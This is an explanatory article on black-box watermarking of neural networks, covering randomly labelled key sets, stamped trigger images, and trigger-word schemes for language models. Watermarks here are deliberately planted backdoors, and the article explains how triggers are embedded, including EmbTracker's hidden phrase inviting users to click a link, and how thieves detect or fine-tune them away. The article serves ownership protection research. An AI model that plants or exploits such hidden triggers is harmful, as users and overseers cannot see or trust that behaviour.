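# Black-box watermarking of neural networks with randomly labelled key sets

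## What a black-box watermark is and what it must prove

A black-box watermark is hidden behaviour that the owner of a neural network trains into it, so that the owner can later recognise a copy by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. In one common version, the owner trains the network to return an arbitrary label for each image in a small secret set. A network that somebody else trained independently will match those labels only occasionally, by chance.

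*Neural Network Watermarking – Technologies* (MPAI, 2026) illustrates the idea with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frog, truck and automobile. An ordinary network given an image that belongs to none of the ten must still pick a class, and in this example it returns "frog" with 10% confidence. A network whose owner has trained it to associate that image with "truck" returns "truck" with 97% confidence. A network that spread its probability evenly over the ten classes would give each one 10%, so the ordinary network's "frog" carries almost no information. A network that returned "frog" with 90% confidence would also fail to match the owner's arbitrarily chosen label, "truck", so the method does not depend on the ordinary network's low confidence.

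The image is a key image, "truck" is its key label, and all such pairs form the key set, which many papers call a trigger set. A marked model is a network whose training included the key set.

MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence) is an international non-profit organisation that writes standards. It published a draft of the watermarking specification for comment in February 2026 and the final version in May. It decided to submit the specification to the engineering body IEEE for adoption without changes, under the number P3315. IEEE (2026) already lists an earlier MPAI specification, on how to measure the properties of such watermarks, as the active standard 3309-2026. The new specification applies those measurements to three techniques, including the key set.

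A key set marks the model itself and serves to establish whether one network is a copy of another. The owner checks the suspected copy's outputs on the secret images, and the answers that ordinary users receive carry no mark. A watermark in generated text or images, by contrast, travels with each piece of content and helps people recognise that a machine made it. The European Commission's code of practice of June 2026 covers content watermarks of this kind. The code is voluntary and offers AI companies a way to comply with the transparency rules of the EU AI Act, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026).

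### The owner, the thief and the judge

Training a good model takes data, computing time and expertise. The owner is whoever paid for these, and a thief is anyone who uses the model without permission. Aramoon, Chen and Qu (2021), in *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!*, give the example of a company that licenses a model for one product and then quietly uses it in another. They assume the thief has plenty of skill and computing power but far less data than the owner, since someone with the same data could train a comparable model honestly. They also expect the thief to alter the model before making money from it. Both the altered model and a new model that the thief trains on the original's outputs are called surrogate models.

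The owner finds a service that behaves suspiciously like their own. The model behind it, called the suspect model, may be a surrogate, or a competitor may have built it independently to solve the same problem with similar data.

Recognising a copy is enough for the owner's private purposes, but an accusation of theft must also convince a third party, such as a court, that has no reason to believe either side. The basic version of the scheme in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) assumes an honest judge because the test reveals the key set, and anyone who has seen the key set can retrain the model to remove the watermark.

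### What an outsider can see of a classifier

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one class from a fixed list. The network computes a probability for each class and chooses the most probable one. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which often number in the millions. Training runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error with a loss function, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A common loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the example's label. If the unmarked network in MPAI's example gives "truck" a probability of 0.10, the loss for that key image is 2.30. At a probability of 0.97, the loss is 0.03. Planting a watermark means reducing the loss in this way for each key image.

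Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Customers do it to adapt a model they have bought, and an owner can do it to add a watermark to a working model.

How much an investigator can check depends on their access to the model. White-box verification means inspecting the weights or the activations, the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an answer. Black-box verification means sending inputs and reading outputs. Aramoon and colleagues point out that a thief who sells access to a stolen model over the internet is unlikely to hand over the weights, so in many disputes only black-box verification is possible.

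Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, observe that black-box watermarks are usually zero-bit, meaning that they show only presence or absence and carry no message. A mark in the weights can more easily hold a string of bits, such as a customer's serial number. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, explains that if every customer receives the same mark, the owner can tell that a model leaked but not who leaked it.

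The first well-known scheme, published by Uchida and colleagues in 2017, used the weights. They averaged and flattened one layer's weights into a list of numbers and multiplied the list by a secret random matrix. Each number in the result gave one bit, which was 0 if the number was negative and 1 otherwise. During training, an extra term in the loss adjusted the weights so that the bits matched the owner's message. Li and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network with 256 hidden bits had a test error of 7.97%, against 8.04% for the same network without them. Reading the message required access to the weights, but schemes that worked by querying the network soon followed. Le Merrer and colleagues proposed one in 2017 that used adversarial examples, which are images with small deliberate changes that can make a network misclassify them. In 2018 Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar presented DeepSigns,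 which has a white-box version and an output-layer version with randomly labelled key images, and Adi and colleagues published their scheme based on backdoors. Jialong Zhang and colleagues, and Guo and Potkonjak, proposed related methods in the same year.

### Why a network can hold arbitrary labels

Adi and colleagues use an abstract picture labelled "automobile" as one of their key images. For the scheme to work, a network has to learn this label without getting worse at recognising automobiles, and it is not obvious that it can.

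Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that standard networks can memorise large sets of random labels. They replaced the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained networks on the result, keeping the same learning-rate schedule. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on these labels. On new images it scored 9.78%, which is chance, because the random labels had no pattern to learn. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images, a larger network learned 95.20% of the random labels. Most of the networks memorised without difficulty, with exceptions such as AlexNet, an older design, which failed to fit random labels when the training also penalised large weights. The networks could also memorise labels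 for pure noise, and began to fit noise sooner than photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do, which makes them easier to tell apart.

The same paper contains a construction that shows why the number of weights matters. A two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labels at all on *n* distinct inputs of *d* numbers each. It works as follows:

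1. Use *d* weights to project every input onto a single line, choosing the direction so that the inputs land at *n* different points.
2. Use *n* weights as thresholds, one just below each point. Each threshold belongs to a unit that outputs zero for every point below it.
3. Choose the remaining *n* weights, which scale the units' outputs, one at a time along the line. Each new unit corrects the output at its own point and leaves the earlier points alone.

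A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. For the 50,000 training images and 100 key images together, the construction needs 2 × 50,100 + 3,072 = 103,272 weights, about a sixteenth of what the small Inception network has. This proves only that suitable weights exist, but experiments show that ordinary training finds them.

A network's answers on images it has not memorised seem to depend largely on its starting weights. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but gave confident, conflicting answers on new ones. This is only an analogy for an ownership dispute, because a competitor's honest model has learned true labels, and networks trained on true labels agreed far more on new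 images. An owner should therefore not count on unmarked models to disagree, and the random choice of key labels has to keep accidental matches rare.

Security researchers had seen this spare capacity mainly as a weakness. Somebody who controls the training can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs. In the definition of Adi and colleagues, *f*(*x*) is the correct label for an input *x*, *T* is the chosen set of inputs, and *T*<sub>L</sub>(*x*) is the wrong label that the trainer wants for each input in *T*. A model *M̂* contains the backdoor if, for some small ε,

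$$\Pr_{x \notin T}\left[\hat{M}(x) \neq f(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \in T}\left[\hat{M}(x) \neq T_L(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon .$$

The left-hand condition requires the model to stay accurate on inputs outside *T* that have a correct label, and the right-hand one to return the planted labels on nearly all of *T*. A key set is a backdoor that the owner plants in their own model to recognise it later.

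### What the mark has to satisfy

Lists of requirements for watermarks range from MPAI's three to Boenisch's eight, and their terms are inconsistent. Boenisch uses "reliability" to mean few missed copies, while Aramoon and colleagues use it to mean few false accusations. Four requirements matter for a key set that is supposed to serve as evidence: the model stays accurate, the mark survives in copies, the test rarely accuses an unrelated model, and nobody can fake a claim.

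A watermark must preserve the model's accuracy, because owners will not use one that ruins the model. On CIFAR-10, Adi and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 93.42% without a watermark and 93.81% for a network trained with the key set from the start. MPAI's results vary more. At its standard setting, the classification error of both test networks changed by 7% relative to the unmarked version, so an error rate of 10% would become 10.7% or 9.3%. At other settings the change reached 28%, but it did not grow or shrink steadily with the setting, which looks more like variation between training runs than harm caused by the watermark.

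A watermark should survive in copies of a stolen model for at least as long as the model is worth using. It cannot survive everything, since a thief with unlimited data and time could always train a fresh model. MPAI counts the watermark as present when the match rate, the share of key images for which the model returns the key label, is above 40%. Ten more epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the training data) left the match rate at 100%, but this was a gentle test that hardly changed the networks' error. Setting half the weights of ResNet8, the smaller of MPAI's two test networks, to zero erased the mark by lowering the match rate to 30%. It also raised the network's classification error by 161%, so a thief would have gained little. Both tests used routine modifications, and there are more effective methods for a thief who wants to destroy a watermark.

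**Few false positives.** A false positive occurs when the test identifies an unrelated model as a copy. With ten classes, an unmarked model has about a one-in-ten chance of matching any single random label, so a match on one key image is weak evidence. Adi and colleagues used 100 key images. Their unmarked CIFAR-10 network matched 7% of the key labels, and an unmarked network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, matched 1%. The marked networks matched all of them. Someone must still choose the decision threshold, the match rate at which the test declares the watermark present. Boenisch describes the extreme case of a test that always reports a match, which would catch every thief but also accuse every honest competitor. According to Li and colleagues, a designer can readily ensure that the test recognises an unaltered marked model, but can never guarantee zero false positives, and so must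 estimate their probability and keep it acceptably small.

**Resistance to forged claims.** A high match rate shows that a model and a key set belong together, but not who made either of them. Anyone with access to a model can send it 100 images, write down the answers, and present the result as a key set with a perfect match rate. Adi and colleagues therefore require that nobody can prepare a key set in advance that fits models they have never seen, and that nobody can use the owner's public verification data to pass as the owner. MPAI's specification does not help here because it excludes cryptographic tools. The owner needs some way to prove that the key set is older than the dispute.

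## How the key images and their labels are chosen

Owners can use key images unrelated to the network's subject, or they can add something to ordinary images. They can draw a label separately for each image, or give the same label to every image that carries a certain logo. These choices affect how often an honest competitor's model matches the key labels by chance and how easily a thief can find the watermark. They also determine whether the owner can make new keys once others have the model.

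### Images from outside the model's subject

The simplest method, used by Adi and colleagues, is to take 100 abstract images and assign each one a random class. This requires neither the training data nor the model, so an owner can do it before training begins. The images don't belong to any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as frog or truck, and Adi and colleagues assume that an unmarked network returns each class with equal probability. Real networks may favor some classes, but because the labels are random, even a network that returned "frog" for all 100 images would match only about ten labels.

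Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepSigns*, also start from meaningless images, but they check each one against the trained model before they accept it. The check relies on the activations inside the network. In the smaller of their two CIFAR-10 networks, the last hidden layer turns every image into 512 numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point. Images of the same class tend to form a cluster of points, and large regions between and beyond the clusters contain almost no training images. The owner looks for key images in those sparse regions:

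1. Run the training images through the finished network and learn how their activations are distributed.
2. Generate a random image and run it through the same network.
3. Count the training images whose points lie within a small distance ε of the new point. If there are fewer than a chosen threshold, keep the random image. Otherwise discard it and generate another.
4. Draw a random class for each image kept.

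The owner takes key images from sparse regions to protect the network's accuracy. If a random image fell among the trucks and the owner trained the network to label it a frog, the network might label some real trucks as frogs too. A sparse region contains few real images that could be mislabelled this way. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues add that sparse regions are specific to each model, while the boundaries between classes are often very similar in different models trained for the same task. They therefore expect key images from sparse regions to reduce false positives, although random labels would keep accidental matches rare even if two models had the same sparse regions.

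A DeepSigns key set takes more work to prepare than a folder of abstract pictures, because the owner needs a finished model and its training data, and has to generate surplus candidates. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues start with 20 times as many candidates as they want, or 400 for a key set of 20, because they later discard those that the marked model failed to learn or to which the unmarked model already gave the assigned label.

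Jialong Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, studied three ways of making key images. The first uses images from an unrelated domain, such as handwritten digits for a network that classifies vehicles. This is close to the approach of Adi and colleagues and takes equally little effort. The second stamps text or a logo on ordinary images, and the third adds noise to them.

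### Ordinary images with an added pattern

Unlike an abstract picture, a stamped photograph still shows a recognisable object. An unmarked network will usually return "frog" for a photograph of a frog with a small logo in the corner, but the owner picks some other class as the key label. The network can therefore match the key labels less often than the one time in ten expected from random guessing among ten classes.

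Unlike a collection of abstract pictures, the pattern can also carry information about the owner. Guo and Potkonjak (2018), in *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks for Embedded Systems*, used a signature made of colour changes too small to see. If *X* is the original image and *P* the pattern, the key image is *X* + *P*. A logo instead replaces part of the image, and Guo and Potkonjak interpret Jialong Zhang's version as a blend, (1 − α)*X* + α*P*, where α is the logo's opacity. Either calculation takes negligible computing, and the owner can apply it to as many images as they like.

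It is difficult to choose how strong to make the pattern. Guo and Potkonjak (2019), in *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking*, explain that a prominent pattern may make unrelated networks misclassify the object, and some will give the key label by chance. A faint pattern avoids this, but a thief can easily erase the network's response to it by fine-tuning. They therefore keep the pattern strong and search for a position where it interferes little with recognition of the object.

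The search uses differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. Each candidate is a list of pixel positions. Its score is the share of 640 training images that an unmarked network still classifies correctly after the owner adds the pattern at those positions. For every candidate in turn, the algorithm picks three others at random and combines them into a new one:

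$$P' = P_0 + F \times (P_1 - P_2),$$

where *F* is a weight that controls the size of the step. The new candidate replaces the old one if it scores higher. A logo moves as a block, so its position takes only two coordinates, and the search can adjust its strength as well. A signature made of scattered pixels is harder to handle, because the algorithm must decide which pixel in one candidate corresponds to which pixel in another. When Guo and Potkonjak paired the pixels at random, the score stalled at about 0.89. Pairing each pixel with the nearest available one solved the problem.

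The signature used on CIFAR-10 had 64 pixels and encoded 128 bits. The search moved the pixels towards the edges of the image, away from the object in the middle. An unmarked ResNet-18 network then returned the key label for 1.08% of the images. The new positions reduced the rate of false matches by up to a factor of ten compared with equally strong pixels in random positions. For logos, the improvement over Jialong Zhang's placement was about a factor of two. The search had used only one unmarked network, but the signature also worked on five newly trained networks of a different design, VGG-13, which gave false matches about 1.15% of the time.

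The stronger, repositioned signature also survived fine-tuning better. Guo and Potkonjak fine-tuned the marked networks on 1,000 test images, as a thief might. The match rate fell by about 74 percentage points for the original faint signature and by 0.3 points for the repositioned one. For logos it fell by about one point with either placement, so the search reduced their false positives but did not make them more durable.

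Guo and Potkonjak calculate that even the twofold improvement makes a false accusation over 25,000 times less likely if the owner sends 20 key images and tolerates five misses. An unmarked network would need at least 15 accidental matches, and halving the probability of each divides the overall probability by roughly 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768. The real gain is probably smaller, because this calculation treats the 20 answers as independent. All 20 images carry the same pattern, and if the pattern makes a network misclassify one image, it may well cause the same mistake on others.

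### Adversarial examples with their true labels

Le Merrer and colleagues gave their key images correct labels. Their method, frontier stitching, uses adversarial examples close to the boundary between two classes. According to Adi and colleagues, some of these examples fool the original network and others do not, and the owner fine-tunes the network to classify all of them correctly. The key label for an altered picture of a truck is therefore "truck".

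This method is attractive because the owner never has to train the network to give a wrong answer. But every other competent network should also return "truck", so the watermark distinguishes the owner's model only to the extent that the altered images fool other models. Adi and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly when an adversarial example made for one model will fool another. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues argue that such examples often don't transfer, and that frontier stitching can produce many false positives unless the owner tunes the test carefully.

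Suppose that 60 out of 100 altered images fail to fool a competitor's network. Under frontier stitching, that network would match 60 key labels even though it was not stolen. With random labels and ten classes, it would match about ten. Making the network more resistant to adversarial examples would make the competitor look even more like a thief under frontier stitching, but would not change the expected number of matches with random labels. The owner can calculate that number in advance from the number of classes, without predicting how other people's models will behave.

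### Separate random labels or a shared rule

Wrong labels don't have to be random. An owner might label every image with a logo "truck", or use a fixed substitution that labels stamped frogs as trucks and stamped trucks as ships. Accounts of Jialong Zhang's scheme disagree on whether it used one target class or random ones. The original paper's abstract mentions only "pre-specified predictions", which would fit either.

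Guo and Potkonjak's results show that their labels must follow a rule. Their marked CIFAR-10 network returned the key label for 93.67% of signed images that it had not seen in training. Labels drawn separately for each image would have given the network no pattern to learn, so it could not have predicted them for new images this well. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was almost the same, 93.49%, which suggests that the network identifies the object, detects the signature, and substitutes one class for another.

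An owner who makes keys with a rule has an unlimited supply. They can sign a new photograph years after selling the model and expect a copy to respond. An owner with 100 randomly labelled images has only 100 keys and can't add more to a copy a thief already has. Guo and Potkonjak regard this as a weakness of fixed key sets, because the limited number of queries limits the strength of the proof. Adi and colleagues mention that owners can plant several key sets at the start and reveal them one at a time, but warn that planting too many reduces the model's accuracy.

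Random labels have the advantage, however, when part of the key leaks. If the owner reveals ten of 100 randomly labelled images, the other 90 labels remain as unpredictable as before. Adi and colleagues chose random images and labels partly for this reason. A thief might start looking out for similar pictures, such as abstract art, but would still not know what to train the model to answer. If the owner instead reveals a few photographs that share a logo and a label, the thief learns the whole rule. They can then stamp the logo on their own photographs, label these correctly, and train the copy on them to ignore the logo.

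A thief with access to the weights may not need a leak, because they can search for a small pattern that pushes many different images into the same class. The search uses ordinary gradient descent but adjusts the pattern's pixels instead of the network's weights. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the thief has probably found the logo or something that works equally well. This search depends on a single pattern having the same effect on many images. Separately labelled abstract pictures have no pattern in common, and Adi and colleagues argue that choosing them at random makes attacks of this kind extremely hard.

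Random labels also make each query better evidence, because 100 queries with a shared label can amount to little more than one query repeated 100 times. The network that returned "frog" for every abstract picture matched about ten of 100 random labels. If the owner had labelled every picture "frog", it would have matched all 100, and an innocent competitor would have looked certain to be guilty.

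An owner who expects one serious dispute therefore has good reason to prefer separate random labels, while one who wants to check hundreds of suspicious services may prefer a pattern. Some designs try to combine the two approaches. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023), a survey, describes a scheme that assigns labels with a chaotic formula. The output looks random, but anyone with the exact starting values can reproduce it. According to the survey, an attacker who knows the pattern on the images still cannot produce a valid key set.

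### Trigger words in language models

Recent designs for language models use words rather than images as keys, and they compute the keys themselves from a secret. This ties the keys to a particular owner and makes a false ownership claim harder to invent. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. Changing one row of the table changes how the model processes that token without changing the other rows.

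Cheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *VertMark*, use this table to mark language models that specialise in medicine, finance or law. The watermark makes a rare word behave like a common one. Planting it takes four steps:

1. Join the owner's name, a private secret and a counter into one message. Sign the message with RSA, a method that produces a signature only the holder of a private key can make, and put the signature through SHA-256, a function that turns any data into a number that looks random.
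2. Use this number to pick a trigger word from a list of rare words, each of which accounts for between 0.001% and 0.01% of the specialist training text. Increase the counter and repeat until there are eight triggers.
3. Choose eight common words that matter in the field, by hand, and pair them with the triggers at random.
4. Overwrite each trigger's embedding with a scaled copy of its partner's, plus a little random noise to make the copying harder to notice.

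The process requires no training and takes about 11 seconds. The marked models scored within one point of the originals on all 13 tasks in the main experiment. On a financial question-answering task, the verification score was 91% with triggers from the chosen range of rare words, but about 60% with triggers ten times rarer or ten times more common.

There is no key label in this scheme. To test a suspect model, the owner sends pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains the common word and the other its trigger. In a copy, the two words should have nearly the same effect. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, Cheng and colleagues also try a control word that resembles the trigger but has no part in the watermark. If *a* is the number of answers that change when the trigger replaces the common word, and *b* is the number that differ between the trigger and the control, the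 score is

$$\frac{b-a}{b} \times 100\%.$$

With 80 pairs of prompts, *a* = 4 and *b* = 40 would give a score of 90%. For free-text tasks, a separate model measures how similar the two outputs are in meaning, and the score is the share of pairs that are similar enough.

Marked models scored between 80% and 94% on the 13 tasks. The method's weak point is false positives, which varied widely by task. The unmarked model never behaved as if watermarked on three tasks, but it did so for 21.8% of the prompts on a medical document task. Some answers hardly depend on any single word, so swapping the word makes no difference whether or not the model is marked. Cheng and colleagues have to measure the false positive rate for each task, whereas with randomly labelled keys one can estimate it reasonably well without an experiment.

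*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, finding out who leaked a model. In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. A central server sends each of them a copy, combines their updates and sends out the new version, so any participant could sell their copy.

EmbTracker gives each participant their own trigger word. The participant signs a message with their private key, and the server hashes the signature to select a word from the model's vocabulary. The server has already trained an embedding that makes the model produce a chosen output, and it copies this embedding into the row for each participant's trigger before sending out the model. In Llama-2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, one embedding has 4,096 numbers, less than a millionth of the total. The server needs to train the embedding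 only once, however many participants there are, but it reinforces the watermark in each round of joint training.

All the triggers lead to the same target output. For classification it is a fixed class, and for question answering it is a fixed phrase inviting the user to click on a link. The trigger word identifies the participant. The server tries every participant's trigger on a leaked model and looks for the only one that produces the target at least 90% of the time.

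Zhao and colleagues tested this with ten participants on 11 datasets, using two ways of dividing each dataset. The correct trigger produced the target in 95% to 100% of cases. The model's accuracy usually stayed within one or two points of a version without a watermark, and the largest drop was 3.4 points, on a dataset of questions about images. The researchers assumed that dishonest participants do not know about the watermark and do not cooperate. This is a substantial assumption, because two participants who compared their embedding tables would find differences only in the rows for their own triggers.

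### Hidden messages in robot-control models

Wrong answers are a poor choice of watermark for a model that controls a robot arm, because a wrong movement could be dangerous. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked on such models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return movements. The models also have no short list of classes from which to draw a random label, and two good models may perform the same task in very similar ways.

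GuardVLA hides the same six-bit message in all the camera images used for training, as a faint change to the pixels, but keeps the correct movements as the training targets. The model still learns its normal job, and training on the altered images leaves a trace in its internal activations. To detect the trace, the owner trains two extra components. One replaces the projector, which passes information from the vision part of the model to the language part. The other is a classifier that replaces the part that outputs movements and gives a probability that the model carries the watermark. The owner trains both to distinguish the marked model from two comparison models, one trained on clean images and the other on images with different hidden messages.

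Across two robot models and four groups of tasks, the detector gave the marked versions an average probability of 99.7% to 100%, and the unmarked versions at most 0.6%. For a third robot model, the owner slightly warped the images instead of hiding a message in them, and the results were similar. Success rates on the robots' normal tasks changed by −2.8 to +3.6 percentage points, with no consistent direction.

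The replacement projector was essential. When Sun and colleagues trained only the classifier, it gave a 98% probability to a clean model that its developers had released separately, which would have led to a serious false accusation. Adding the projector reduced this to 0.01%. The two components together have 427 million weights, and the owner must store a separate pair for each protected model, whereas a key set for an image classifier is a small folder of pictures and a list of labels.

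GuardVLA does not meet the definition of black-box verification. The operator of the suspect robot can withhold the weights but must let the investigator connect new components to the inside of the model. A thief who provides only the model's output movements over the internet could refuse this access, and the owner would have no key image to send instead.

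## How fine-tuning teaches the model the key set

The owner teaches the network the key set by training it on a mix of the key images and its normal training images. The proportions matter because too little training on the key images leaves the watermark incomplete, and too much can damage the network.

### One loss for two tasks

Let *D* be the ordinary training data, *K* the key set, and *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) the probability that a network with weights θ gives to label *y* for image *x*. The owner looks for weights that minimise

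$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} -\ln p_\theta(y \mid x) \; + \; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{(x,y)\in K} -\ln p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The left-hand term is the average loss on ordinary images, and the right-hand term is the average loss on key images. λ sets how much the key images count.

Training on the ordinary loss alone produces an unmarked model. If the network trained only on the key loss, it would learn the key labels through whatever weight changes were quickest, even if they made it worse at classifying frogs and trucks. Networks trained only on a new task often lose an old one in this way, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. With the ordinary loss included, any change that makes the network worse at its normal job raises the total loss, and later training steps counteract it.

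A small λ can be enough because a trained network starts out very wrong about the key images, and an image influences a training step more when the network is further from the desired answer. For this loss, the slope with respect to the network's score for the desired label has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives that label. A photograph that the network already classifies correctly with 99% confidence contributes 0.01, while a key image whose label has a probability of 10% contributes 0.90. As a rough gauge, two such key images contribute 1.8 in total, compared with 1.0 for 100 such photographs. The imbalance shrinks as training proceeds, and a key image contributes only 0.03 once its label's probability reaches 97%.

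Owners have to find a suitable λ by trial. In *Explanation as a Watermark* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used a similar weighted sum to mark an image classifier and the language model GPT-2, although their watermark does not consist of wrong labels. They tried weights from 0.1 to 5, and most worked, but large weights tended to reduce the model's ordinary performance more, and small ones could leave the watermark incomplete.

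### Two key images in every batch

Training usually handles images in small groups called batches and updates the weights once per batch. For CIFAR-10, Adi and colleagues used batches of 100 images and added two randomly chosen key images to each. They didn't report a value for λ, but we can work it out from these numbers. The key set's average loss counts 2/100 as much as the ordinary images' average loss, so λ is 0.02. On ImageNet, where the batches had 256 images, λ was about 0.008.

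Although key images make up only a small share of each batch, the network sees each one often. One pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images takes 500 batches, which together contain 1,000 key images. There are only 100 different key images, so each appears about ten times per epoch, or about 600 times over 60 epochs, compared with 60 times for an ordinary photograph. The extra repetition helps the network memorise labels that follow no pattern.

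Adi and colleagues also tried adding four or eight key images to each batch, but two gave the best results. They suspect this is because of batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, while the finished network uses running averages of both from training. Abstract pictures may produce unusual activations, and the more of these pictures a batch contains, the more they distort the statistics.

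Suppose an activation averages 0 for photographs and 5 for key images. Two key images in a batch of 102 would shift the batch's mean to about 0.1, and eight in a batch of 108 would shift it to about 0.37. Adi and colleagues argue that extra key images put more focus on the key set and slow convergence, so the network takes longer to settle on good weights. This is only a hypothesis, and they report no experiment that isolates it. Going from two key images to eight also quadruples λ, which might slow convergence even without batch normalisation.

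An owner can mix the key images into the training batches of a new model from the start, which means processing about 2% more images, or do the same while continuing to train an existing model. Watermarks trained in from the start proved harder to remove.

Fine-tuning is more practical for an owner who wants to trace leaks by giving each customer's copy a different key set. The owner can train one model and then fine-tune a copy for each customer. Including a different key set from the start of training would require a complete training run per customer.

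### Planting spare keys and filtering them

DeepSigns, by Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, starts with a trained model and 20 randomly labelled candidates for each key the owner wants. It fine-tunes the model on all the candidates together with part of the original training data.

The fine-tuning uses the original optimiser settings, except for a learning rate ten times smaller. The learning rate η sets the size of each step in the update

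$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The finished model already has good weights, and large steps towards the key labels could carry it away from them. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues chose the lower rate to prevent a loss of accuracy on legitimate inputs. Training should continue until the model returns the assigned labels almost perfectly, for example for more than 99% of the candidates.

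The owner then runs every candidate through both versions of the model. A candidate qualifies only if the marked model returns its assigned label and the unmarked model does not. The owner selects the final key set at random from the candidates that qualify.

For example, an owner who wants 20 keys for a ten-class model starts with 400 candidates. The unmarked model already assigns the random label to about one in ten of them, so the owner discards about 40, leaving about 360. If the marked model failed to learn 1% of the candidates, the owner would lose another three or four and could choose the 20 keys from about 356.

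If the owner discards every key image whose assigned label the unmarked model already returns, that model scores zero on the final key set, although a competitor's model can still match some of the labels by chance. Adi and colleagues did not filter their key set this way, and their unmarked CIFAR-10 network returned the assigned labels for seven key images.

When the owner starts with 400 candidates, the marked model memorises nearly all of them, including the 380 that the owner doesn't select. The owner could keep any usable ones among those 380 in reserve in case the original 20 become public. But the model has to learn 20 times as many arbitrary labels as the final key set contains, which may reduce its accuracy.

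### The cost in accuracy and time

Adi and colleagues compared marked and unmarked versions of ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. The table gives the share of ordinary test images that each version classified correctly. All the marked networks also gave the assigned label for every key image.

| Data set | Unmarked | Key set included from the start | Key set added to a trained model |
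|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 73.62% |
| ImageNet | 66.64% | 66.51% | not reported |

No marked network's accuracy differed from its unmarked counterpart's by more than 0.39 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 both marked versions did slightly better. On ImageNet, top-1 accuracy (the correct class is the network's first choice) fell by 0.13 points, but top-5 accuracy (the correct class is among its first five) rose by 0.10. These small changes look like normal variation between training runs. Adi and colleagues report one figure per network, with no range over repeated runs, so their results rule out a large loss of accuracy but not a loss of a few tenths of a point.

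The black-box version of DeepSigns had similarly little effect on the accuracy of two of its three test networks. Accuracy rose from 98.54% to 98.59% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 91.42% to 91.48% for the larger CIFAR-10 network. The smaller CIFAR-10 network improved much more, from 78.47% to 81.46%. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues attribute such gains to regularisation, because the key images add a little noise to training, which can keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

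The three-point gain may simply come from the marked network's additional training at a lower learning rate, which often improves a network that hasn't finished learning. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues could have checked this by fine-tuning a second copy in the same way without key images, but they don't report doing so. The result shows that 20 keys did no visible harm, but it is weak evidence that a watermark improves a model.

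An independent comparison, *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), found a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. It implemented 11 watermarking schemes, including that of Adi and colleagues, and tested them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adding a watermark typically reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. DeepSigns reduced it by more than three points on ImageNet, but this was the white-box version, which hides its message in the activations and has no randomly labelled key images.

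Differences in the training procedure and the networks may explain part of the gap between this result and the near-zero accuracy losses in the original papers. To speed up embedding, Lukas and colleagues repeated the 100 key images 100 times for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, that gives 10,000 key images to at most 50,000 ordinary ones, so key images would make up at least a sixth of the training data, compared with about 2% in the original procedure. A loss of one point is still small enough for many owners to accept.

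Watermarking adds little to the time and cost of training. Lukas and colleagues trained an unmarked CIFAR-10 model in about an hour on a single Tesla P100, a graphics processor they could rent for $0.43 an hour. Schemes whose key images don't depend on the model, like that of Adi and colleagues, added about 20%, or 12 minutes. An ImageNet model took 100 hours to train, and even the slowest scheme added only a little over 1.6% to that time. At that price, the ImageNet model cost $43 to train and less than a dollar to mark.

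However, overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. Lukas and colleagues noticed that some schemes that stamp a pattern on images from one class can leave the network unable to recognise that class at all. Losing one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points, but it would be a serious problem for a wildlife service whose model could no longer recognise tiger sharks. Lukas and colleagues recommend checking the accuracy of each class separately. This check matters most for stamped photographs because, unlike abstract images with scattered labels, they repeatedly train the network to assign pictures of one real object to another class.

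### Whether the backdoor makes the model less safe

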